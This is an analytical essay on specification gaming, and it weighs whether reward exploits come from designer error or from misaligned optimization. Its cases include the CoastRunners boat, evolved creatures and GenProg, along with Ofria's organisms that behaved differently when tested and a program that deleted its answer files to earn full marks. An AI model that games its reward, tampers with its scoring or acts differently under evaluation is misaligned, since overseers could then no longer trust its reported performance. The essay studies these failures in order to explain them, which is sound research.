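# Specification gaming: designer error or misaligned optimization?

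## Rewards, proxies and the two readings of an exploit

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind gave this definition in *Specification gaming* (2020), having collected about 60 examples. The best known are a boat in a video game that circles a lagoon for points instead of finishing its race, and simulated creatures that evolved to topple over instead of walking. A neutral word for such behaviour is *exploit*.

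Researchers have interpreted exploits in two ways. On the *designer-error reading*, an exploit happens because engineers specified the task badly, and the fix is to correct the specification. On the *misaligned-optimization reading*, an exploit is evidence that optimizers pursue the measure against the intention behind it, and do so more as they grow stronger. Krakovna and colleagues accepted parts of both. They attributed exploits to a badly specified task "rather than any flaw in the RL [reinforcement learning] algorithm", but also warned that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

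### How a score becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system, or agent, observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. The *reward function* is the rule that produces the number. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, give the example of a household robot that receives positive reward for putting a mug in the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Training aims at the total over a whole run, the *return*:

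$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{n} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent starts by acting more or less at random. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's parameters, which in modern systems are the weights of a neural network, to make actions that led to high returns more likely in similar situations. After many rounds, the network encodes a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The trained policy usually runs without the reward function.

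An agent is trained to maximise the sum of its rewards, so a reward rule that looks sensible at each step can favour absurd behaviour over a whole run. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes a tiny grid world in which an agent has 200 steps and should be fed on as many of them as possible. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. Suppose a designer who wants to encourage drinking gives one point for every step on which the agent is fed or not thirsty. The best-scoring policy is to walk to the water and stay there drinking, which collects nearly 200 points although the agent never eats. Booth and colleagues also asked 30 expert practitioners to train the best agent they could for a simple grid world, and 53% wrote reward functions that failed to encode the task, partly because they judged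 how good each situation was in itself, while the algorithm added the rewards up.

An evolutionary algorithm works without step-by-step rewards. It starts with a population of candidates, such as robot bodies, control programs or antenna shapes, and tests each one, using a *fitness function* to give it a single score. The algorithm copies the high scorers with random changes, often mixes parts of two parents, discards most of the rest and scores the new generation. After many generations, it produces a design whose ancestors all scored well. Engineers have sent antennas designed this way into space. Dharna and colleagues also point out that evolution and reinforcement learning have arrived at closely related exploits in simulated walking, and they conclude that the problem isn't specific to any one optimization method. A few anecdotes from each method are enough to support that conclusion,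 but they can't show how often either method goes wrong.

### Proxies and specifications

Both procedures have access to the designers' purpose only through the score, which is usually a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. Rudner and Toner (2021) give an example involving an animal in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University. A captive dolphin in Mississippi learned that its handler would give it fish in exchange for trash. It began storing trash in a corner of its habitat and tearing off small pieces, so that one item earned several fish. The handler presumably wanted a clean pool but rewarded each piece of trash delivered. This reward served the handler's goal until the dolphin learned to deliver more pieces without making the pool cleaner.

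Rudner and Toner distinguish three specifications. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, the *design specification* is the proxy the designer writes down, and the *revealed specification* is the behaviour that results. For the dolphin, these would be a clean pool, a fish for each piece of litter, and hoarding litter in the corner.

Dharna and colleagues give two reasons why even careful designers use proxies. The true goal may occur so rarely that rewarding it alone teaches nothing, as with winning the dungeon game NetHack, where researchers commonly train on the game score instead. Or the goal may be hard to state precisely, like a suitably polite tone. Current language models are also trained on proxies. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers build them from human annotations, labels produced by other AI systems, or programs that check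 answers. Let $r^{*}(x,y)$ be the true, unobserved value of output $y$ given input $x$, and let $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ be the proxy. The reward is misspecified when $\tilde{r}$ fails to preserve the ordering that $r^{*}$ puts on outputs. Ordering matters more than the size of the gap between the two. A proxy that overrates every output by five points does no harm, because the best output still ranks first. But a proxy that is accurate on nearly every output and ranks a bad one highest is dangerous, because maximizing the proxy selects that output.

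Researchers use the word *specification* in narrower and broader senses. Rudner and Toner mean the objective function. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards, and they count a task as misspecified when the designers made a false assumption about the simulator's physics, even one they never consciously considered. The broad sense is more useful for discussing exploits, since many of them depend on the environment and leave the reward rule untouched. But it also makes a fault in the specification very easy to find after an exploit has occurred.

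### Two claims that an experiment could upset

Experiments can test both readings. To test the designer-error reading, researchers can change the specification and retrain with the same learning algorithm. If the reading is correct, the exploit should disappear and the intended behaviour should replace it.

Correcting the reward sometimes fixes the behavior. In one of the accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected, an agent playing *Pokémon Red* received reward for seeing new screens and got stuck in front of animated water and flowers, which kept producing them. Its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent then explored the map. In another account, though, agents in a benchmark based on the strategy game *StarCraft II* let enemy shields regenerate so that they could damage them again for more reward. After the researchers patched this, the agents went on to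 break the simulator.

A defender of the designer-error reading can reply that the simulator's weakness was one more fault in the specification. This is true on the broad definition. But if "specification" covers every assumption that later proves false, then an exploit demonstrates a faulty specification by definition, and no result could count against the reading. To make an empirical claim, the defender has to hold that a manageable number of repairs yields the intended behaviour, and that the behaviour then lasts.

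The opposite experiment tests the misaligned-optimization reading. It keeps the specification fixed and strengthens the optimizer, with a larger network, longer training or finer control over actions. The reading predicts that the measured score will keep rising while the intended outcome gets worse. Checking this requires a measure of the intended outcome that isn't used in training. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) provides one in a set of small test environments, each with a performance function hidden from the agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that engineers do something similar in everyday work, by logging real task metrics separately from the training reward. If stronger systems did as well as weaker ones on the hidden measure, or better, that would be evidence against the reading.

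One experiment varies the specification and the other varies the optimizer, so both predictions can come true of the same system.

### Cause, fault and prediction

Much of the disagreement over exploits comes from treating three questions as one: what caused the exploit, who (if anyone) is at fault, and what we can predict from it about other systems.

An exploit rarely has a single cause, if a cause is anything that would have made a difference to whether it happened. Dharna and colleagues trace the flower-watching in *Pokémon Red* to a reward for novelty, an environment with random animations, and an agent that saw raw pixels. Removing any of the three would prevent this particular exploit. An engineer will name the reward as the cause, mostly because it is the easiest of the three to change.

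Being at fault means violating a standard of conduct, as well as causing a bad result. In a comparison from Krakovna and colleagues, a student who copies homework knows what the teacher wanted. Dharna and colleagues argue that the NetHack agents that scored points by lingering in the early levels of the dungeon had no such knowledge, and they blame the choice of game score as a proxy for progress. That moves the fault to the designers without showing that they were careless. If more than half of a group of experts write a faulty reward for a toy world, individual negligence explains little, and the general practice of reward design looks like a better target for criticism.

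Whether an exploit can be predicted is a separate question from who is at fault for it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) illustrates this with a simulated highway where cars join from a ramp and a learned policy controls some of the cars. The true objective was mainly a short average commute, but the researchers deliberately trained the policy on average speed, which seems nearly the same. Small networks learned to merge, slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging car on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the many cars on the main road no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped car did not move.

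The fault in this case lies wholly in the specification, because the researchers planted it there, and putting commute time back would remove it. Yet the same faulty reward was nearly harmless with a small network and disastrous with a large one. An engineer who had tested only the small network would have seen traffic flowing and no reason to change anything. Both readings can therefore be right, the designer-error reading about where the fault lies and the misaligned-optimization reading about what follows from it.

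It is less clear how general the pattern is. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulated settings, and the true reward fell in five of them, abruptly in four of those five. One of the four proxies where it did not fall rewarded a plane in the Atari game *Riverraid* for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks typically flew better and also earned more real points, though some agents found a bug that froze the plane safely in place. Because the researchers chose the proxies, these results do not show how often ordinary reward functions fail. They do show that resemblance between proxy and goal gives limited protection, since exploits appeared even though the two were strongly correlated in most cases.

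### Three things that might be "the optimizer"

The misaligned-optimization reading is a claim about optimizers, but "optimizer" can refer to the training or search process, the trained policy, or the people who keep adjusting both.

The training process is an optimizer by any definition, because it searches through possible networks or designs for those that score well. It optimizes the score and not the designer's intention, but that tells us almost nothing, because only the score guides the search.

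Whether the trained policy is an optimizer is an open question in each case. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but does no searching; the optimizer was the person who designed it. A policy's behaviour may likewise result from optimization even if the policy itself does not optimize for anything. The boat that circles its lagoon could be following a plan to gain points, or it could have acquired a habit of turning left at a certain place, and its path would look the same in both cases.

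In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it, so a robot rewarded for putting trash in a bin may come to pursue goals involving trash and bins without valuing reward itself. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for everything that reliably accompanied it in training. Turner later limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly without learning a model of the world. He also allowed that some agents could come to value reward. His argument doesn't rule out a reward-seeking policy, but it does mean that an exploit alone is poor evidence of one.

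The people who design a reward are optimizers too. They run the training, look at the result, change the reward and run it again. Of 24 practitioners whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The people know what they want, but this outer loop corrects only the failures they notice. Rudner and Toner observe that the simplest exploits, such as a simulated robot moving in physically impossible ways, usually become obvious well before deployment. They worry more about slow, subtle failures that no test setting exposes, such as recommendation systems that learn to serve extremist material because it keeps some users engaged.

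A reward function that engineers have adjusted until the behaviour looks right may also work only for the learner they tested it on. Booth and colleagues ranked reward functions by how well the resulting agents did at the real task, and found that the rankings were largely uncorrelated across learning setups. They also found that 68% of the experts in their study had fitted a reward to their own choice of algorithm or settings.

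## The boat race: what was rewarded and what the agent learned

CoastRunners is a boat-racing browser game. In 2016, OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark of racing games while running experiments on Universe, its software for training and evaluating AI agents. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. Clark and Amodei write that they assumed the score would reflect "the informal goal of finishing the race", so they thought the game could measure how well a system races.

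The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track. Its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat can reach by completing the course normally.

The evidence comes from one agent in one game, described in a blog post. Clark and Amodei don't name the learning algorithm or say how many runs and how many people the 20% figure is based on. They also don't report a second training run with a corrected reward. They conjecture that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. The experiment shows that the exploit scored well, but not how a different reward or a stronger agent would have changed the behavior.

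Either side can quote the post. Its title puts the fault in the reward function, but its text also describes a reward that encourages the agent to "subvert its environment" and calls for algorithms that don't attempt this. "Subvert" is a strong word for what the agent did, since the game gives points for hitting targets.

### Who designed the task

The designer-error reading blames whoever specified the task, and in CoastRunners several groups had a hand in that.

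The game's makers placed the targets, made them reappear and decided how many points they were worth, all with human players in mind. Dharna and colleagues observe that a human player understands that hitting the targets isn't the primary objective. A score doesn't have to reward finishing the race when players already want to finish.

The OpenAI researchers trained the agent on the game's existing score instead of writing their own reward function, and an assumption they made about that score turned out to be false.

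The learning algorithm was designed to raise whatever score the environment supplies, and it raised this one above the human average. Krakovna and colleagues regard such a result as a good sign when the purpose is to develop algorithms, because the goal then is an agent that achieves its given objective, whether or not it uses a loophole. OpenAI's benchmark served something close to that purpose. The lagoon agent's score was a valid measure of how well the algorithm maximises a score, but an engineer who looked only at the scores would have wrongly concluded that the agent raced better than people do.

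The researchers' step looks most like an error, because they used the score for a purpose it didn't fit. The error was small, and they caught it by watching the boat and then published it.

### How the story changed in the retelling

Later accounts differ on where the points for the targets came from. Krakovna and colleagues use the boat as their example of badly designed *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent extra rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. They write that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks along the track, and that this changed the optimal policy to going in circles. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a similar account, in which the reward for intermediate targets was an incentive to complete laps.

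In OpenAI's own account nobody at the company added these points. They were the game's score, and the agent trained on that score.

The difference matters for assigning fault. Engineers who add target points to a reward for finishing make a mistake that researchers had described in print by 1998 and knew how to avoid by 1999. Adopting a ready-made score is a different mistake, that of trusting a number designed for another audience and purpose. Krakovna and colleagues' version is a defensible description of how the points work, because the points do act like shaping relative to the goal of finishing. But readers who learn the story from it will picture an OpenAI engineer choosing to reward green blocks, which no engineer there did.

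A case study for a 2025 textbook, Broadview Press' *Case Study*, follows OpenAI on this point, describing the game's built-in scoring as a proxy for winning and classifying the case under misaligned objectives. It wrongly calls CoastRunners an Atari game. One discussion question is how the researchers could have designed the experiment to avoid the exploit, for instance by rewarding race completion directly, which treats the exploit as entirely the fault of the people who ran the experiment.

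Dharna and colleagues ask whether the agent would still have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the track had no lagoon. This is a question about the map, which the game's makers drew without reinforcement learning in mind. The theory of shaping partly answers their question.

### Why circling can beat finishing

An example with invented numbers shows how the score could favour the lagoon. Suppose the lagoon pays 30 points every 10 steps for as long as the boat keeps circling. The course pays 10 points every 5 steps, takes 60 steps and then ends the race. With a discount factor of 0.99, a boat that circles forever earns

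$$30\,(\gamma^{10}+\gamma^{20}+\gamma^{30}+\dots)=\frac{30\,\gamma^{10}}{1-\gamma^{10}}\approx 284$$

and a boat that runs the course earns

$$10\,(\gamma^{5}+\gamma^{10}+\dots+\gamma^{60})\approx 88.$$

After discounting, circling earns about 196 points more than finishing the race. To reverse this, a designer could add a bonus $B$ for crossing the finish line. The boat gets there at step 60, when discounting has reduced each point to about 0.55, so finishing becomes optimal only when $0.55B$ exceeds 196. Without rounding, the threshold is about 358 points, three times the combined reward for all twelve targets on the course.

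In this example, the boat earns 3 points per step in the lagoon and 2 on the course. Circling would score higher than racing even without that advantage, because the lagoon's points never run out. It would still score higher if each ten-step circuit earned only 10 points, half of what the boat would earn in ten steps on the course.

The bonus needed to make the boat race also depends on the discount factor, which is unrelated to the race itself. Raising it to 0.999 makes the agent give more weight to the distant future and increases the threshold to about 3,045 points, because an endless loop is then worth far more. At 0.9, the threshold is about 927, because a bonus sixty steps away is worth only 0.2% of its full value. A bonus set slightly above the threshold for 0.99 would therefore no longer make the boat race if someone changed the discount factor.

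If there is no discount and every run lasts 1,000 steps, circling throughout earns 3,000 points. A boat that circles 94 times and then runs the course from the lagoon earns 2,820 plus 120 plus the bonus, so any bonus above 60 points is enough to make it finish. But however large a fixed bonus is, the boat does best by circling for 940 steps and finishing at the last possible moment, because the bonus is the same whenever it finishes.

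An agent can learn an exploit that earns no more reward than the intended behaviour. *AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a boat race on a five-by-five board. The track runs around a wall, and every second square on it has an arrow pointing clockwise. The boat loses 1 point per move and gains 3 for entering an arrow square in the direction of the arrow, so a boat doing laps collects +2, −1, +2, −1. A boat that steps on and off a single arrow collects the same sequence, so the two policies have equal return at any discount. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses this environment and reports that an agent trained on the visible reward alone learns the stepping exploit. This may be because moving between two squares is easier to learn than a whole lap. The exploit's hidden performance score stays at zero.

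### The bicycle and the soccer robot

The term *shaping* comes from animal training. Parr's (2024) lecture slides, *Shaping*, give the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. Waiting for the dog to do the whole task by chance would take too long, so the trainer rewards it first for entering the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. The trainer changes the reward as the dog improves. In reinforcement learning, engineers more often write the extra rewards once and leave them in place, so an agent can keep collecting the reward for an early step.

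Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into the same problem 18 years before the boat race. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, they wanted an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent gained reward by getting closer to the goal and lost nothing by riding off in another direction. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward whenever it headed towards the goal and receiving no penalty when it headed away.

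The bicycle story has also changed in the retelling. Marklund and colleagues describe the agent circling the goal instead of the starting point. In Parr's version, the extra reward is for balancing, and the agent circles because turning towards the goal might make it fall. The versions differ on which reward caused the circling, but in each one the agent can keep circling indefinitely.

Parr's other example is a soccer robot whose natural reward is for scoring goals. An engineer adds a reward for getting the ball, and the robot "vibrates", touching the ball continually and never trying to score. Parr notes that the engineer could try to balance the two rewards, but that this is hard. The changing thresholds in the boat example give one reason why.

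Marklund and colleagues describe the general fault as treating a means as an end. Their model has three states, which are a common state where the agent spends most of its time, a waypoint that is useful only because it leads to the goal, and the goal itself. The true reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the waypoint and a large number at the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and has to wait for another chance.

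Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, the average wait is 100 steps, and somebody gives the waypoint a reward of 5 because good things follow from being there. An agent that goes to the goal whenever it can takes about 102 steps per round and collects 105 points, roughly 1 per step. An agent that stays at the waypoint collects 5 per step, so the faulty reward favors it, even though its true reward of −1 per step is the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of this sort makes the faulty reward favor the worst policy when the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

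They expect trouble wherever the agent can rarely reach the real goal but can revisit some promising but worthless state at will. CoastRunners fits this description well, because a boat finishes a race once while the targets in the lagoon keep reappearing. Their theorem covers only the three-state model, though, and the extension to richer environments is a conjecture supported by examples. In one example, an agent played the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a reward function that a network had learned, so no engineer chose which states to reward. Reaching the top of a ladder is a step towards the key that completes the level. The learned reward gave credit for being there, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

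### Shaping rewards that an agent cannot farm

A year after the bicycle paper, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add. Their method gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, such as an estimate of how near it is to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives, on top of the ordinary reward, the extra amount

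$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The agent gains by moving to a state of higher potential and pays when it moves back down. Without discounting ($\gamma=1$), the extra reward for a trip through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ is

$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+[\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\dots+[\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_{n-1})]=\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the potentials at the two ends remain (a telescoping sum). On a closed loop, the two ends are the same state, so the sum is zero whatever the loop's size or shape, and the agent gains nothing by going around again.

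With discounting, the same cancellation gives $\gamma^{n}\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$. As the run goes on, the first term shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. One trip around a loop may add or subtract a little, but over the whole run every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the policies keep the ranking they had under the ordinary reward.

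In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) applies this to a simplified bicycle. The bicycle moves along four positions in a row, losing 1 point per move and earning 100 for reaching the goal from the last position. If a designer adds 3 points for every move forward, going forward one place gains 2 points overall and going back loses 1. Each round trip then gains 1 point, so a bicycle that goes back and forth forever will eventually collect more points than one that rides to the goal. If the designer instead gives the positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a move forward still adds 3 points, but a move back subtracts 3. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

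Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, theirs is the only form of extra reward that is safe without further assumptions about the environment. For any other form, as Parr puts it in his slides, there is some environment in which it changes the optimal policy. An unsafe extra reward can still be harmless in other environments. Points for targets are unsafe in general, but on a track without a lagoon, or with targets that stayed down once hit, the boat might have raced instead of circling, and testing the same score there would not have revealed the problem.

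Not everyone changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper, though Parr tells his students that everybody did. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026), on teaching a humanoid robot to kick a ball, uses the potential form for only one term, a measure of balance. It notes that this term's weight, unlike the others, can be set aggressively because it doesn't trade stability against the quality of the kick. The other terms, including rewards for being near the ball and for staying upright, are ordinary ones that the engineers had to balance by hand. To keep the robot from just standing there to collect reward, they cut the reward for staying upright to a tenth until the robot touches the ball.

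The guarantee also has conditions that are easy to break. The discount in $F$ must match the agent's own, and Parr mentions that engineers sometimes leave it out. The agent can then gain a little reward by moving to a state of high potential and staying there, because the formula no longer subtracts $(1-\gamma)\Phi$ for each step it remains. The potential must also be zero when a run truly ends, or the agent will have a reason to prefer ending in one place over another. But when a run stops only because time is up, setting the potential to zero would reward or penalize the agent for where it happened to be.

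Even with all these conditions met, the theorem would not have been enough for CoastRunners as OpenAI describes it. It guarantees that extra rewards leave the best policy for the original reward unchanged, which helps only if the original reward expresses the goal. If engineers had written a reward for finishing and added target points as guidance, as in Krakovna and colleagues' version, they could have replaced those points with a potential based on distance along the course. Any finishing bonus, even a small one, would then have been worth more than circling in the lagoon. But OpenAI's agent was trained to maximise the game's score, which came from target points, so someone would first have had to write a reward for finishing the race.

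## Evolved creatures and other exploits of faulty simulators

CoastRunners worked as designed, and the agent did well on a score that the researchers had misread. In other well-known exploits the software contained a mistake, such as an error in a physics simulation or a scoring program that gave full marks to a wrong answer. Many of these cases come from evolutionary algorithms. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* from the researchers who had run the experiments. Until then, those researchers had mostly shared them with each other in person.

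The organisers sent a call to mailing lists in the field, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes, which they sorted into four categories. In *misspecified fitness functions*, the score rewarded something other than what the experimenter intended. In *unintended debugging*, evolved candidates exploited an unknown bug in software or hardware. Most stories in the other two categories, *exceeded experimenter expectations* and *convergence with biology*, involve no exploit. In one of these stories, the designers of a six-legged robot wanted a fast gait for every combination of how often each foot touches the ground, and assumed that it could not walk without using its feet. The algorithm produced a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

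The collection isn't a fair sample, because the organisers asked for surprises and kept a minority of the submissions. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners to find out how common such surprises are, and they warn that hindsight makes the outcomes look more predictable than they were.

### Sims's creatures

Karl Sims evolved the most famous examples in 1994. His creatures were made of rigid blocks, and a small network read their sensors and applied forces at their joints. Virtual genes encoded both the body and the network. In each generation, Sims typically kept the best fifth of a population of 300. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) presents the creatures that did well at swimming, walking and jumping, and points to outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating".

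Some of the creatures Sims evolved for walking fell over instead. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like motion. Selection produced tall, rigid bodies that toppled, and some of them somersaulted to travel further. When a tower of height $H$ topples without sliding, its midpoint moves sideways by $H/2$. Over ten seconds that is an average speed of $H/20$, so a tower twice as tall scores twice as much, without any working muscles. Real walking gets harder with size, because Sims made strength grow with the cross-section of a creature's parts while weight grew with their volume. He stopped the exploit by letting every creature collapse before the test began, running the simulation without friction or muscle force until its centre of mass stopped sinking.

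The other group exploited errors in the simulated physics. Sims had designed the swimming score with some care. It used the greatest distance from the starting point, so swimming in circles earned little, and it gave more weight to speed late in the test, so one initial push wasn't enough. But his simulator at first calculated motion with Euler's method, which moves each part in a straight line for a short time step $\Delta t$ and then works out the forces again. This is accurate enough for slow movement. For a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring, with angular frequency $\omega$, each step multiplies the energy by

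$$1+(\omega\,\Delta t)^2.$$

The simulator adds 0.01% to the energy per step when $\omega\,\Delta t$ is 0.01, and 25% when it is 0.5. Some creatures twitched small body parts very fast, and the accumulated errors pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. In the jumping tests, creatures that knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way triggered a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air. After Sims patched these errors, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

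A perfect simulator would have stopped the twitching but not the falling, since a tower of real blocks also falls over, and its midpoint moves horizontally as it falls. The swimming score needed no correction because Sims wanted fast swimmers.

Other simulators had similar errors. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a re-implementation of Sims's work on ordinary PCs, reports deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics engines. Lehman and colleagues describe a later case in which Cheney and his co-workers evolved soft robots. To save computing time, their simulator took longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells. Selection then favoured robots with only a few cells, and the steps became so long that a robot's lowest cells sank into the floor between calculations. The simulator pushed them out again with a corrective force, and the robots used the energy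 this added to vibrate across the ground. The team fixed the problem by increasing the damping, raising the minimum size and changing how the simulator chose its time step.

### A corrected score that failed again

*Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) proposed an algorithm that evolves robot bodies together with the neural networks that control them. Lehman and colleagues report that Krčah also bred simulated creatures to jump, and first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Typical creatures stood about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its centre of gravity was already high.

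Krčah then changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the start, so a tower that stood still earned nothing. In the next experiments, some very tall creatures scored nearly ten times as high as before. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung into the air. Turning a 70 cm pole upside down lifts its foot by about 70 cm, which is ten times the height of the earlier jumps.

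Sims had used nearly the same score for jumping, but he measured the height of whichever part was lowest at each moment, while Krčah tracked one particular block. In a somersault, the head is the lowest part by the time the foot is high, so Sims's score would have given the pole creature little credit. The scores alone suggested success, and Krčah found the problem by watching the creatures.

### Where the fault can lie

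The fault behind an exploit can lie in any of three places:

- *The measure.* The quantity that the designers chose to score differs from what they want, and it would still differ if all the software worked perfectly.
- *The simulated world.* The candidates act under rules that differ from the ones the designers believe they have set up.
- *The implementation of the measure.* The designers chose a sensible quantity, but the code or procedure that computes it reports the wrong value.

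The falling creatures and both of Krčah's jumpers exploited the measure, while the twitching swimmers exploited the simulated world. Faults in the simulated world need not involve physics. In an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters always alternated food and poison, and the networks that evolved ignored the objects and did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. Randomizing the order solved the problem.

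GenProg, an algorithm that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs, has exploited a flawed measure even though it was implemented correctly. In *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair*, Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues define a program's fitness with test cases, some of which trigger the bug while others encode what the program must do. In one evaluation, the broken program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. The tests worked, but they didn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, which a human programmer would take for granted. Another project limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

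Another experiment scored candidate programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once, all from programs that were still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave every candidate full marks when the files were missing. Comparing output with the right answer is a reasonable measure, so the fault was in the implementation.

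Feldt's 1997 aircraft experiment is harder to classify. He evolved software to control the brakes that bring a plane to a halt when it lands on an aircraft carrier. The plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the brake pressure on the drums. A good program stops the plane without putting too much force on the hook, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect scores appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. The evolved programs created a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as an old car's mileage counter does after 99,999. In the scoring, zero force counted as a perfectly gentle landing.

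Lehman and colleagues locate the overflow in the physics simulator, which suggests a fault in the simulated world. But these programs scored as excellent brakes, even though a brake that exerts no force can't stop a plane. The force used for scoring was apparently no longer the force that slowed the simulated plane. If so, the implementation of the measure was also at fault.

In Ofria's experiment, the fault was in the measurement procedure. He studied self-copying programs that ran faster, and so replicated faster, when they performed certain tasks. He wanted to hold replication speed constant to examine robustness to mutation separately. Each time a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. The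 test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment, but replication rates kept rising. Some organisms now performed the tasks that sped up replication only part of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of seeming slow when tested, and if it passed, it could later benefit from the tasks. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, during the experiment, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

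Lehman and colleagues classify GenProg's deleted files, Ofria's organisms and the falling creatures as cases of misspecified fitness functions. This classification is fair if the category covers any difference between what experimenters asked for and what they meant. It is less helpful for choosing a repair, because a better definition of replication rate would not have solved Ofria's problem.

### Q*bert, reward gaming and reward tampering

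In the arcade game *Q\*bert*, the player jumps between platforms to complete a level while being chased by enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s to train neural networks on eight Atari games, including *Q\*bert*. The method starts from one network with about 1.7 million parameters. In each round it makes 798 copies with random changes, lets every copy play one game and ranks them by score. A weighted average of the best copies, 50 in the main experiments, becomes the next starting point.

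Two odd strategies emerged in *Q\*bert*. In one, the agent stopped trying to finish the level and repeatedly jumped off the platform when an enemy was right beside it, and the enemy followed and died. In the other, the agent completed the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the platforms blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million within the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous best was around 24,000, and the developers of a different version of *Q\*bert* had not known about the bug.

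The bug was hard to trigger reliably. With the same trained network and slightly different starting conditions, 22 of 30 evaluation games ended with a low score. Training time may also have mattered. After the equivalent of one hour of training, none of the three runs averaged more than 8,000 points. After five hours, one run averaged about 263,000, and the other two stayed below 17,000. This only weakly supports the claim that more optimization produces more exploitation, because it rests on one run of three.

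Krakovna, who compiled the public list *Specification Gaming Examples*, used its entries to distinguish two problems. In *reward gaming*, the designers chose the wrong reward function, and the agent exploits it. In *reward tampering*, the reward function is implemented incorrectly or is part of the environment, where the agent can affect it. She classified the CoastRunners boat as reward gaming and the blinking platforms in *Q\*bert* as reward tampering.

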